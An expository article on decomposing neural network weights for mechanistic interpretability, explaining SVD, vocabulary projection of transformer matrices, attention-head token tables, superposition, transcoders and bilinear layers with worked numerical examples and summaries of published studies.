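# Parameter-Space and Weight-Based Decomposition of Neural Networks

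## Weights, activations and mechanisms

A trained neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on example data, and engineers don't decide what any individual weight does. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such networks compute their outputs. Most researchers in the field study activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. A smaller group studies the weights themselves, often by trying to split them into parts that each do a separate job.

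### The matrices in a network

A neural network is built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. With the common choice ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, the layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b). Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that biases can be treated as an extra column of W, so they need little separate treatment. Writing the entries of all the matrices as one long list makes the whole network a single point in parameter space, which has one axis for each weight.

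Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each, and updates that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. In the paper's terms, which are now standard, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it multiplies its result by another matrix and adds the product back. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

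Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads, which work in parallel and add their results. Each head has four matrices. To compute how much information to move from an earlier token j to token i, the head multiplies the stream at i by the query matrix W_Q and the stream at j by the key matrix W_K, then takes the dot product of the two. It converts the scores for all earlier tokens into positive fractions that add up to one. It then multiplies the stream at each earlier token by the value matrix W_V, averages the results using those fractions as weights, multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at i. An MLP layer processes each token separately. One matrix expands the stream into a larger number of neurons, a nonlinearity acts on each neuron, and a second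 matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer with four attention layers, four MLPs and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each attention layer has six heads of 128 dimensions, and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. With the heads in each layer stacked together, the model has 24 matrices containing about 28 million weights, excluding the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

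Single entries of these matrices are poor units of explanation. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the residual stream, and every matrix connected to it to match, changes the entries entirely but leaves the model's behaviour the same. MLP neurons are a partial exception because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which singles out their axes. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

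### Rank-one pieces

A rank-one matrix is an intermediate unit between a single entry and the whole matrix, and is about as simple as a matrix can be. It is the outer product uvᵀ of a write vector u and a read vector v. Applied to an input x, it takes the dot product of v and x and multiplies u by the result. For example, if u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). For x = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the output is (3, 6). For x = (1, −3), the dot product is 0 and so is the output. Every output is a multiple of (1, 2). A rank-one matrix therefore responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction.

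Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. The table shows three decompositions of the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A semicolon separates the rows of each piece.

| Decomposition of W | Pieces | Respond to (1, 0) | Respond to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5] + [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5] | both | the first |
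| One piece per column | [2, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 1; 0, 2] | the first | both |
| Three pieces | [1, 1; 1, 1] + [1, 0; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 0, 1] | the first two | all three |

All three give the same output on every input. Many others do too, because for this W we can choose any two read vectors that do not lie on one line and find write vectors that make the sum equal W. In general, if the columns of U are the write vectors and the columns of V are the read vectors, then W = UVᵀ, and any invertible matrix M of the right size gives another decomposition, W = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ).

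Singular value decomposition (SVD) picks one of the infinitely many decompositions by requiring the read vectors to be orthogonal to one another, and the write vectors too. This fixes the pieces, apart from signs and ties. But there is no prior reason to expect the working parts of a trained network to be orthogonal. If W only ever receives multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the decomposition by columns is more economical, because only one piece is active on each input. If W only receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), SVD is more economical. W is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from W alone which description is better. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make this point more generally in *Weights Read and Write Features*, arguing that the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses on its data. Methods for decomposing weights differ mainly in the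 condition they add to pick one decomposition.

### Superposition

The number of pieces is also undetermined, and it can exceed the number of dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents more features (distinct properties of the input) than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. This causes interference, in which an input with one feature also produces a weaker reading along the directions of others. When features are rare, they seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the interference.

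Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with small ReLU networks trained to pass a list of features through a narrow layer and then recover them. With five features, two dimensions and features that were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were made rarer, networks of this kind began to store extra ones in directions that were no longer all at right angles. They added that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

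Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three features lie in a plane, along unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature strengths. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is present. No decoder can tell these two cases apart, so the scheme works only if features rarely cancel in this way.

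The matrix that reads the features in this example has three rows, two columns and rank two, so SVD splits it into two pieces. Its two singular values are equal, so SVD does not determine a unique pair. The more natural account has three pieces, one for each feature, with that feature's direction as the read vector. When an input contains only the first feature, deleting the other two pieces does not change the output after the ReLU. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) gives SVD's inability to handle superposition as one reason for looking beyond it. The other is that SVD treats one matrix at a time, while a mechanism may extend over several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore allow a matrix to have more rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents, than it has rows or columns.

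A neuron that responds to several things is not by itself evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues explain that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, rotating both by 45 degrees relative to the neurons makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the features remain perpendicular.

### Ablation and mechanisms

Ablation means removing or shrinking part of a network to see whether the network's output changes. For a matrix split into rank-one pieces, one multiplies each piece by a factor between 0 and 1, sums the results, and runs the network with the altered matrix. Ablating a piece has no effect on a given input if the incoming activation is orthogonal to the piece's read vector, or if the piece writes only to neurons that the ReLU holds at zero with or without it.

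An ablation can be misleading even if it leaves the output unchanged. For example, adding an arbitrary component P and its negative, −P, to any decomposition leaves the sum the same. Deleting both has no effect, but deleting only one may change the output a great deal. The result of a test of unimportance can therefore depend on whether it covers one particular set of deletions or every combination of them.

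Mechanism is harder to define, but in this literature it means a part of the network's computation that does one job and that the network uses on only some inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they start without strong presuppositions about what a mechanism is, and assume only that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms, or not all to the same degree, on every input. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of them work, gives an example in its plain-language *Paper Summary*. A model's weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France, and on unrelated prompts it should be possible to remove that knowledge from the weights without harm. A parameter component is a vector in parameter space proposed as one mechanism, and it may combine rank-one subcomponents from several matrices.

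The idea that networks divide up in this way is a substantial assumption. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toys. They can point out that the obvious units, such as neurons, attention heads and whole layers, often fail to match individual, interpretable computations. This is a reason to look for other units, but it does not show that there are any.

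### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The leading methods for decomposing activations learn their units from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes a long vector of coefficients, z = ReLU(Uh + b), from the activation h and then reconstructs h as Dz + c, where the columns of D are the learned directions. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many coefficients at once. Researchers have trained SAEs with 16 million directions on GPT-4 activations. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such a figure as a count of the model's features, because researchers choose the number of directions and many of them probably overlap.

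A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, with only a few of its many units active at a time (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The common version imitates a single MLP. A cross-layer transcoder takes the input of one MLP and, jointly with the transcoders of the other layers, predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. Transcoders are far wider than the MLPs they imitate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, used transcoders with 163,840 hidden units each for the Qwen-3 language models.

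Dunefsky and colleagues wanted the imitation to give them a set of connections that hold across all inputs. Along the direct path through the residual stream, the effect of one transcoder unit on a unit in a later layer is the product of two factors. One is the earlier unit's activation, which depends on the input, and the other is the dot product of the earlier unit's write direction with the later unit's read direction, which is the same for every input. One can also guess what a unit responds to without running any text through the model, by multiplying its read direction by the matrix of token vectors. For one unit in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

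This already involves reading weights, but they are the transcoder's rather than the original network's, so researchers disagree about how to classify transcoders. Cao and colleagues count them as a special case of parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues count them as activation-based methods because a transcoder replaces the layer with a function of a different form, which is hard to relate back to the original weights. A transcoder is not a parameter decomposition if the parts must add up to the original network's weights.

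### What to take apart

Activations show what a network represents on a given input, while the weights determine what it computes from those representations on every input. Researchers disagree about which of the two to decompose. Activation-based methods identify what was active and what it did, but according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), they have not yet yielded a canonical way to factor the model itself into a small set of reusable mechanisms. The same paper suggests that if training stores the mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to search for them there. Cao and colleagues regard the two views as complementary and decompose weights and activations together. The small matrix W above gives some support to that position, because the inputs it receives determine which of its decompositions is economical. Even a weight-based method will therefore usually need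 activations to choose between decompositions.

The main families of methods can be told apart by what they require of a good decomposition.

- Methods that read matrices directly mostly rely on SVD, and so require orthogonal pieces within a single matrix. A related technique multiplies a direction in the weights by the unembedding matrix and checks whether the highest-scoring tokens have something in common.
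- Work on bilinear layers changes the network instead. These layers multiply two linear functions of the input together in place of the usual nonlinearity, which leaves weights simple enough for linear algebra to decompose.
- Studies of modularity look for groups of neurons or weights with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside it, or for a small subnetwork that can do a task alone.
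- Methods based on the loss landscape judge a direction in parameter space by how the network's behaviour changes when the weights move along it. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) belongs here. It seeks directions of which a few suffice, on each input, to reconstruct the gradient (the list of how sensitive a measure of the output is to each weight), and does not require them to reconstruct the weights.
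- Ablation-based methods, which are attribution-based, stochastic and adversarial parameter decomposition (APD, SPD and VPD), impose the longest list. In the version that *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) gives, the pieces must sum to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, each input must activate as few as possible, and one must be able to ablate the inactive ones in any combination without changing the output.
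- Cao and colleagues tie each rank-one piece to a feature in the activations and require the active pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix on real data. They left out VPD's separate loss terms for parameters and ablations after tests in which these had mixed or negative effects.
- Models that take another network's weights as input need no decomposition at all. Researchers train them to predict some property of a network from its weights, and judge them by how well they predict it for networks outside the training set.

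## Reading weight matrices through singular vectors and vocabulary

The least compute-intensive way to look for functional parts in a network is to take its matrices one at a time, apply standard linear algebra, and check whether a person can interpret the resulting pieces. This requires no training and, in its purest form, no data. Researchers usually choose the pieces with SVD and label them by projecting them into the model's vocabulary, which means scoring each direction against every token.

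### How SVD finds its pieces

SVD is easiest to picture as a search. It first finds the input vector of length 1 that the matrix W stretches most. This is the first read vector, v₁. The length of Wv₁ is the first singular value, σ₁, and its direction is the first write vector, u₁. The search then repeats among inputs orthogonal to every read vector found so far, until W sends all remaining inputs to zero. W is the sum of the pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and the number of pieces is at most the smaller of W's two dimensions. In practice, one computes the read vectors as eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are vectors that WᵀW rescales without turning. The scaling factors, called eigenvalues, are the squared singular values.

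For example, let W have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the singular values of W are about 6.7 and 2.2. W sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which are also perpendicular. The rank-one pieces [1.5, 1.5; 4.5, 4.5] and [1.5, −1.5; −0.5, 0.5] sum to W. The squared singular values add up to 50, as do the squared entries of W. Dropping the second piece loses 10% of that total, and no rank-one matrix is closer to W than the first piece.

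Reversing the signs of u and v together leaves a piece unchanged, so neither end of a singular direction is inherently the "positive" one. Singular vectors are also unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. If two singular values are 5.00 and 5.01, changing the matrix by about 0.01 can turn their singular vectors into quite different mixtures of the original two, although the plane they span barely changes.

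### What chance would produce

Training normally starts from random weights. If a large m-by-n weight matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between s|√m − √n| and s(√m + √n). The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution within this range.

An MLP matrix in a small transformer often measures 768 by 3,072. If its entries were independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values would fall in a band from about 27.7s to 83.1s, or (√3,072 ± √768)s. Each of the 768 rows would have a length of about 55.4s, and if the rows were exactly perpendicular, every singular value would equal that length. Chance overlaps between rows spread the values by about 27.7s in each direction. With s = 0.02, the band runs from 0.55 to 1.66, so a singular value of 3 would be very hard to attribute to chance.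 For a square matrix, the band starts at zero, so only singular values above its upper edge stand out from chance.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) applied this baseline to the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. It estimated s from each trained matrix because regularisation during training had shrunk some of the Llama matrices. In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention output matrices, whose singular values stayed close to the random band. In Pythia, a layer near the output had many more large singular values than one near the input.

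Martin and Mahoney had earlier studied image-recognition networks in the same way and described the spectra of well-trained ones as heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest values thin out gradually, roughly as a power law, instead of stopping at the edge of a band. According to Staats and colleagues, later work by Martin and others took large outliers as a sign of a well-trained matrix. Brown also applied SVD to image networks and found a similar distribution of singular values.

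An outlier shows that the entries are not independent noise, but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction. To test this, Staats and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering each weight matrix. Its eigenvectors are the uncorrelated directions in which those activations vary. They then recorded each read vector's largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would score a little over 0.1. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, read vectors from outside the band scored above 0.5, and those from inside it scored much lower.

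The high scores occurred for both the largest and the smallest singular values. A direction with a small singular value can matter, even though the matrix shrinks inputs along it, because those inputs may be large. A singular value of 0.5 applied to an input component of 20 contributes as much as a singular value of 5 applied to a component of 2. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to align with the data within the first thousand training updates, and some of those with the smallest did so only late in training. Removing small singular values increased the models' prediction error. The damage was significant after fine-tuning on a task, even where the same values had seemed unimportant beforehand. Keeping only the top few directions, as most of the studies below do, may therefore discard directions the network uses.

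The spectrum alone doesn't determine what a matrix does, because rotating all the read vectors together leaves every singular value unchanged but can change the function completely. Reading individual vectors from inside the band is also unreliable. In the example above, 768 singular values share an interval 55.4s wide, so neighbours are on average only 0.07s apart, and small changes to the weights will mix their vectors.

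### From directions to words

Projecting a write direction into the vocabulary means multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token. An MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the vector it writes. If mᵢvᵢ went straight to the unembedding, it would add mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ) to the score of token w, where e_w is the unembedding vector for w. Because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, this multiplies the probability of w by exp(mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ)), before rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.7, the factor is about 4. Only the activation depends on the input, so each neuron has one fixed ranking of the vocabulary.

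In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these rankings are meaningful. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer of GPT-2 and of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. The students matched 37% of the top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55.1% in the Wikipedia model.

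They also did this for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and the rates were 16% and 22.7%. These baseline rates are high because related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so even an arbitrary direction will rank some of them together, and people are good at finding themes in a list of 30 words. The gap between real and random vectors is clearer for concepts based on meaning, which accounted for 24.9% of top tokens for GPT-2's real vectors and 4% for the random ones. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because annotators saw tokens without context and many of the tokens were rare words or fragments. They also have some causal evidence, since increasing the activations of ten chosen neurons cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

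### Attention heads as tables of token pairs

The four matrices of an attention head act in pairs. The query and key matrices affect the model only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and the value and output matrices only through W_OW_V. The individual matrices are partly arbitrary, since inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two in a pair leaves their product unchanged. Elhage and colleagues expressed both products in terms of the vocabulary by multiplying them by the embedding matrix W_E, which converts tokens to vectors, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts vectors to token scores. The query-key table, W_EᵀW_QᵀW_KW_E, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. The value-output table, W_UW_OW_VW_E, shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

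In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, the two tables describe a head's whole effect, apart from position and normalisation. They can also explain mistakes. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key table must make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its value-output table must make "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". Neither table links "in" specifically to "mind" or "at" to "bay", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights.

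A head's value-output table has billions of entries, too many to read, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the table's eigenvalues to detect copying, in which a token raises its own score when the head attends to it. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination. Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values is near 0 for a random table. The ratio is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive. It can be computed without building the full table, because the table's nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the much smaller matrix W_VW_EW_UW_O, which has one row per dimension of the head. In the paper's one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, which agreed with inspection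 of the tables.

The test is good evidence of copying but not proof. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Both are positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1 and raises the other's by 2. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not orthogonal. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average.

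Elhage and colleagues later tested the statistic on a harder case, a two-layer model. Some of its heads, which they call induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If this description is right, the value-output table should copy, and the query-key table should match tokens with themselves once one includes the earlier head that passes information along by one position. Both tables should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for all the induction heads.

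### Extending the tables to larger models

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed reading every matrix in a full-sized transformer this way. Let E be the matrix that turns activations, written as rows, into token scores, and let E′ be a right inverse of E, so that EE′ = I. Then xW = (xE)(E′W) for any activation x and matrix W. The first factor is x rewritten as token scores, and the second is W rewritten to act on token scores, so nothing is lost. In practice, though, they replaced E′ with the transpose of E, because people read only the top few tokens, and the top tokens from the exact inverse represented a vector poorly. The readings are therefore approximate, regardless of how one interprets the tokens.

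Much of their evidence consists of examples, which show that readable weights exist but not how common they are. They chose a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads by hand and found token pairs related by gender, geography, spelling or topic. For the MLPs, they drew examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose read and write vectors shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens.

Comparing models gives more convincing evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone judging word lists. Dar and colleagues took two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, projected their weights into the vocabulary and matched the layers by correlation. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other copy, whereas without the projection the matches looked random. They had less success using the vocabulary to translate one GPT-2 model's activations and feed them into the last layers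 of another, which had been trained to classify film reviews. Only three of 11 attempts did significantly better than guessing, with accuracies of around 70%.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the value-output tables to score how well each head implements a given relation. They compiled token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital or adjective to comparative. A head's score for a relation is the fraction of pairs in which the second token is among the top k entries in the first token's part of the table. They used k = 10 for most relations in GPT-2 and Pythia. At that k, a random ranking of 50,000 tokens would succeed on about 0.02% of pairs. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

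To check the scores, they ran Llama-3.1 8B on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted. For most relations, the correlation across heads between the scores from the weights and those from the outputs was between 0.71 and 0.95. It was under 0.5 for two relations, products to companies and works to locations. For the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when heads could attend to the rest of the prompt, because a table of single tokens cannot account for that context.

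They also removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, sometimes as many as 150, and measured accuracy on questions that require that relation. The table shows four of the results for Pythia 12B. The control tasks involve other relations.

| Relation | Accuracy before | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
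| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Object to its category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |

This is about the best evidence that the function of part of a language model can be learned from its weights alone. The result for capitals is especially clear. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for nine of 11 relations they were still larger than those for random heads and control tasks. Because the test removes many heads together, it shows that the scores identify a relevant group, but not that each head in the group performs the relation by itself.

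The method also found every head that earlier studies of GPT-2 small and medium had identified as copying names or supplying capitals, along with 25 and 46 others that do similar things. But it covers only the value-output half of a head, so it shows what a head does with a token but not when the head attends to it. It is also limited to operations expressible as pairs of single tokens, so, as Elhelo and Geva note, it will miss idioms and anything involving position.

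### Singular directions as candidate mechanisms

Many heads have more than one function. Elhelo and Geva found that, among heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B covered more than one of their four categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation). If the head is too large a unit of analysis, its singular directions are an obvious alternative.

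According to Elhelo and Geva, Millidge and Black (2022) projected singular vectors of attention heads and MLP matrices into the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting word lists. In GPT-2 small, medium and large, they examined the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix and used a second prompt to check each proposed label. The share of directions that passed rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. Random matrices produced no coherent lists, though the labelling model tended to invent themes. One direction in a late attention head had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Deleting the fire direction from the weights made the model less likely to complete a suitable prompt with "fire", but deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work. The approach failed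 on query-key products.

The first singular direction was often the least informative, consisting of very common tokens. Brown saw the same thing in the image network VGG-16, where the top direction tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. So the direction that a matrix stretches most doesn't necessarily have a specific function. Elhelo and Geva also object that a list of tokens for one vector leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs, which is needed to say what a head does.

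More recent work uses data to find which singular directions matter. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the query-key, value-output and MLP matrices of a transformer into singular directions and learns a mask that shows how much a task depends on each. One of the tasks is indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most heads relied strongly on only a few directions. Heads that earlier studies had tied to the task used several, and components outside the known circuits had masks near zero. The match with earlier circuits is encouraging, but those circuits came from studying whole heads, so the match can't confirm that singular directions are the right way to divide a head. A small subspace could carry the task even if its natural axes were not singular vectors.

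*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) argues for analyzing transformers without data or training. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders take a lot of compute to train and only approximate the original model, while SVD reproduces the MLP matrices exactly. However, any complete set of rank-one pieces does the same, so exactness is not a reason to choose SVD in particular.

### Where the readings fail

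The most serious weakness of SVD is that it requires the singular vectors to be orthogonal. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms, one that detects "dog" with read vector (1, 0) and one that detects "cat" with read vector (0.8, 0.6). The read vectors overlap, as one might expect for related concepts. The mechanisms write to perpendicular directions, one promoting dog words and the other cat words. SVD returns a large piece that reads the sum of the two vectors and promotes both kinds of words, and a smaller piece that reads their difference and promotes one kind over the other. An input containing only "dog" activates both pieces. A person shown the top tokens of the large piece would probably label it "pets" and think the interpretation had succeeded, even though the piece mixes two mechanisms.

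So a coherent list of words doesn't show that a direction is a mechanism. The fire and ice direction, too, might be one mechanism for temperature or the difference between two separate ones. Superposition adds to the problem, because a matrix of rank 64 has exactly 64 singular components, however many features it handles. *Beyond Components* says its singular directions reveal "superposed and independent computations" within a head, but this can be true only for computations that are nearly orthogonal and no more numerous than the rank.

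Vocabulary projection is also less suited to early layers. It treats a vector as though it went directly to the unembedding, but much of what an early layer writes is used by later layers. Elhelo and Geva had GPT-4o look for patterns in the most prominent token pairs of 2,224 heads. It found patterns in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, and in 20–60% in the early and last layers. (People who checked a sample judged GPT-4o to be right about 80% of the time.) An alternative is to multiply an early layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix, which gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. These describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, without assuming that what is read or written corresponds to tokens. But virtual weights have no token labels to help interpret them, and the number of layer pairs grows with the square of the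 depth.

Normalisation layers are a smaller difficulty. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, and again before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues and Dar and colleagues leave out this rescaling, arguing that it mainly changes the length of a vector. Omitting it is reasonable when ranking the tokens that a single vector promotes, and Geva and colleagues confirmed that their findings held with normalisation included. The omission is harder to justify when predicting the size of an effect, because the scaling factor depends on everything else in the stream.

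None of these methods accounts for the nonlinearity inside an MLP. Suppose one singular piece of the first matrix contributes (2, −1) to a pair of neurons and another contributes (−1, 2). Applying a ReLU to each contribution separately gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which sum to (2, 2), but applying it to their sum gives (1, 1). Because the effects of the pieces on the output don't sum to the effect of the whole matrix, even a perfect reading of both MLP matrices would leave the layer's function unexplained. Bilinear layers avoid this problem, and eigenvectors can describe a whole bilinear layer.

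## Bilinear layers and polynomial networks

A bilinear layer computes g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A third matrix P then maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. This multiplication replaces the ReLU and makes every output a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients that follow directly from the weights. Mnih and Hinton described a layer of this kind in 2007. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) later proposed using such layers to make networks easier to interpret.

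### The obstacle in an ordinary MLP

Sharkey rewrites a ReLU layer as ReLU(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx. The "modifier vector" m(x) has a 1 for each neuron with a positive input and a 0 for the rest. If we knew m(x), the layer would be the matrix W with some rows set to zero. But the only general way to find m(x) is to compute Wx and check the signs, which amounts to running the layer.

If a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount when x₁ + x₂ exceeds x₃ and has no effect otherwise. The effect of x₁ depends on the other inputs, so no fixed number in the weights can express it. Smoother functions such as GELU have the same problem, but the entries of m(x) vary continuously between 0 and 1.

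In a bilinear layer, the modifier vector is Wx, which is linear in the input. The product of any two inputs x_j and x_k therefore has a fixed coefficient in each output.

### Interaction matrices and their eigenvectors

Write w_a and v_a for row a of W and V. Neuron a computes (w_a · x)(v_a · x), which equals xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x. To get the output along a direction u, we add up the neurons with weights u_a. (For a direction in the residual stream, we first multiply it by Pᵀ.) Since x appears on both sides, swapping w_a and v_a changes nothing, and we can average the two versions:

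Q = ½ Σ_a u_a (w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)

The output along u is then exactly xᵀQx. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix, because each entry gives the strength with which a pair of inputs acts on the output. Q is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λᵢ and orthogonal eigenvectors eᵢ of length 1, and

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)².

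Each eigenvector contributes its own squared term, with no cross terms. If we keep only the k terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, we get the closest rank-k matrix to Q.

The simplest case is a single neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which computes g = x₁x₂. Here Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so the eigenvalues are ½ and −½ and the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The two squares recombine as they should:

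½ · (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½ · (x₁ − x₂)²/2 = ¼ · 4x₁x₂ = x₁x₂.

For x = (3, 2) the terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6. For x = (3, 0) they are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel.

The second input shows a limit of the method. We would naturally describe this neuron as a gate that needs both inputs, but x₁ alone activates both eigenvectors, and the output is zero only because their contributions cancel. The gate description and the eigendecomposition are both exact. As with SVD, the eigenvectors will mix mechanisms whose input directions overlap.

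Eigenvectors also depend on the chosen output direction. Suppose a layer has two outputs, y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁² − x₂². The eigenvectors for y₁ lie at 45 degrees to the axes, those for y₂ lie along the axes, and those for y₁ + y₂ lie about 13 degrees away from them. The obvious output directions for a classifier are its classes, but a layer in the middle of a language model has no such obvious set.

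Squaring also removes the sign of the input, so x and −x give the same output. Adding biases gives (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), which has a linear part and a constant as well as the quadratic part. Appending a fixed 1 to the input lets the same algebra handle all three.

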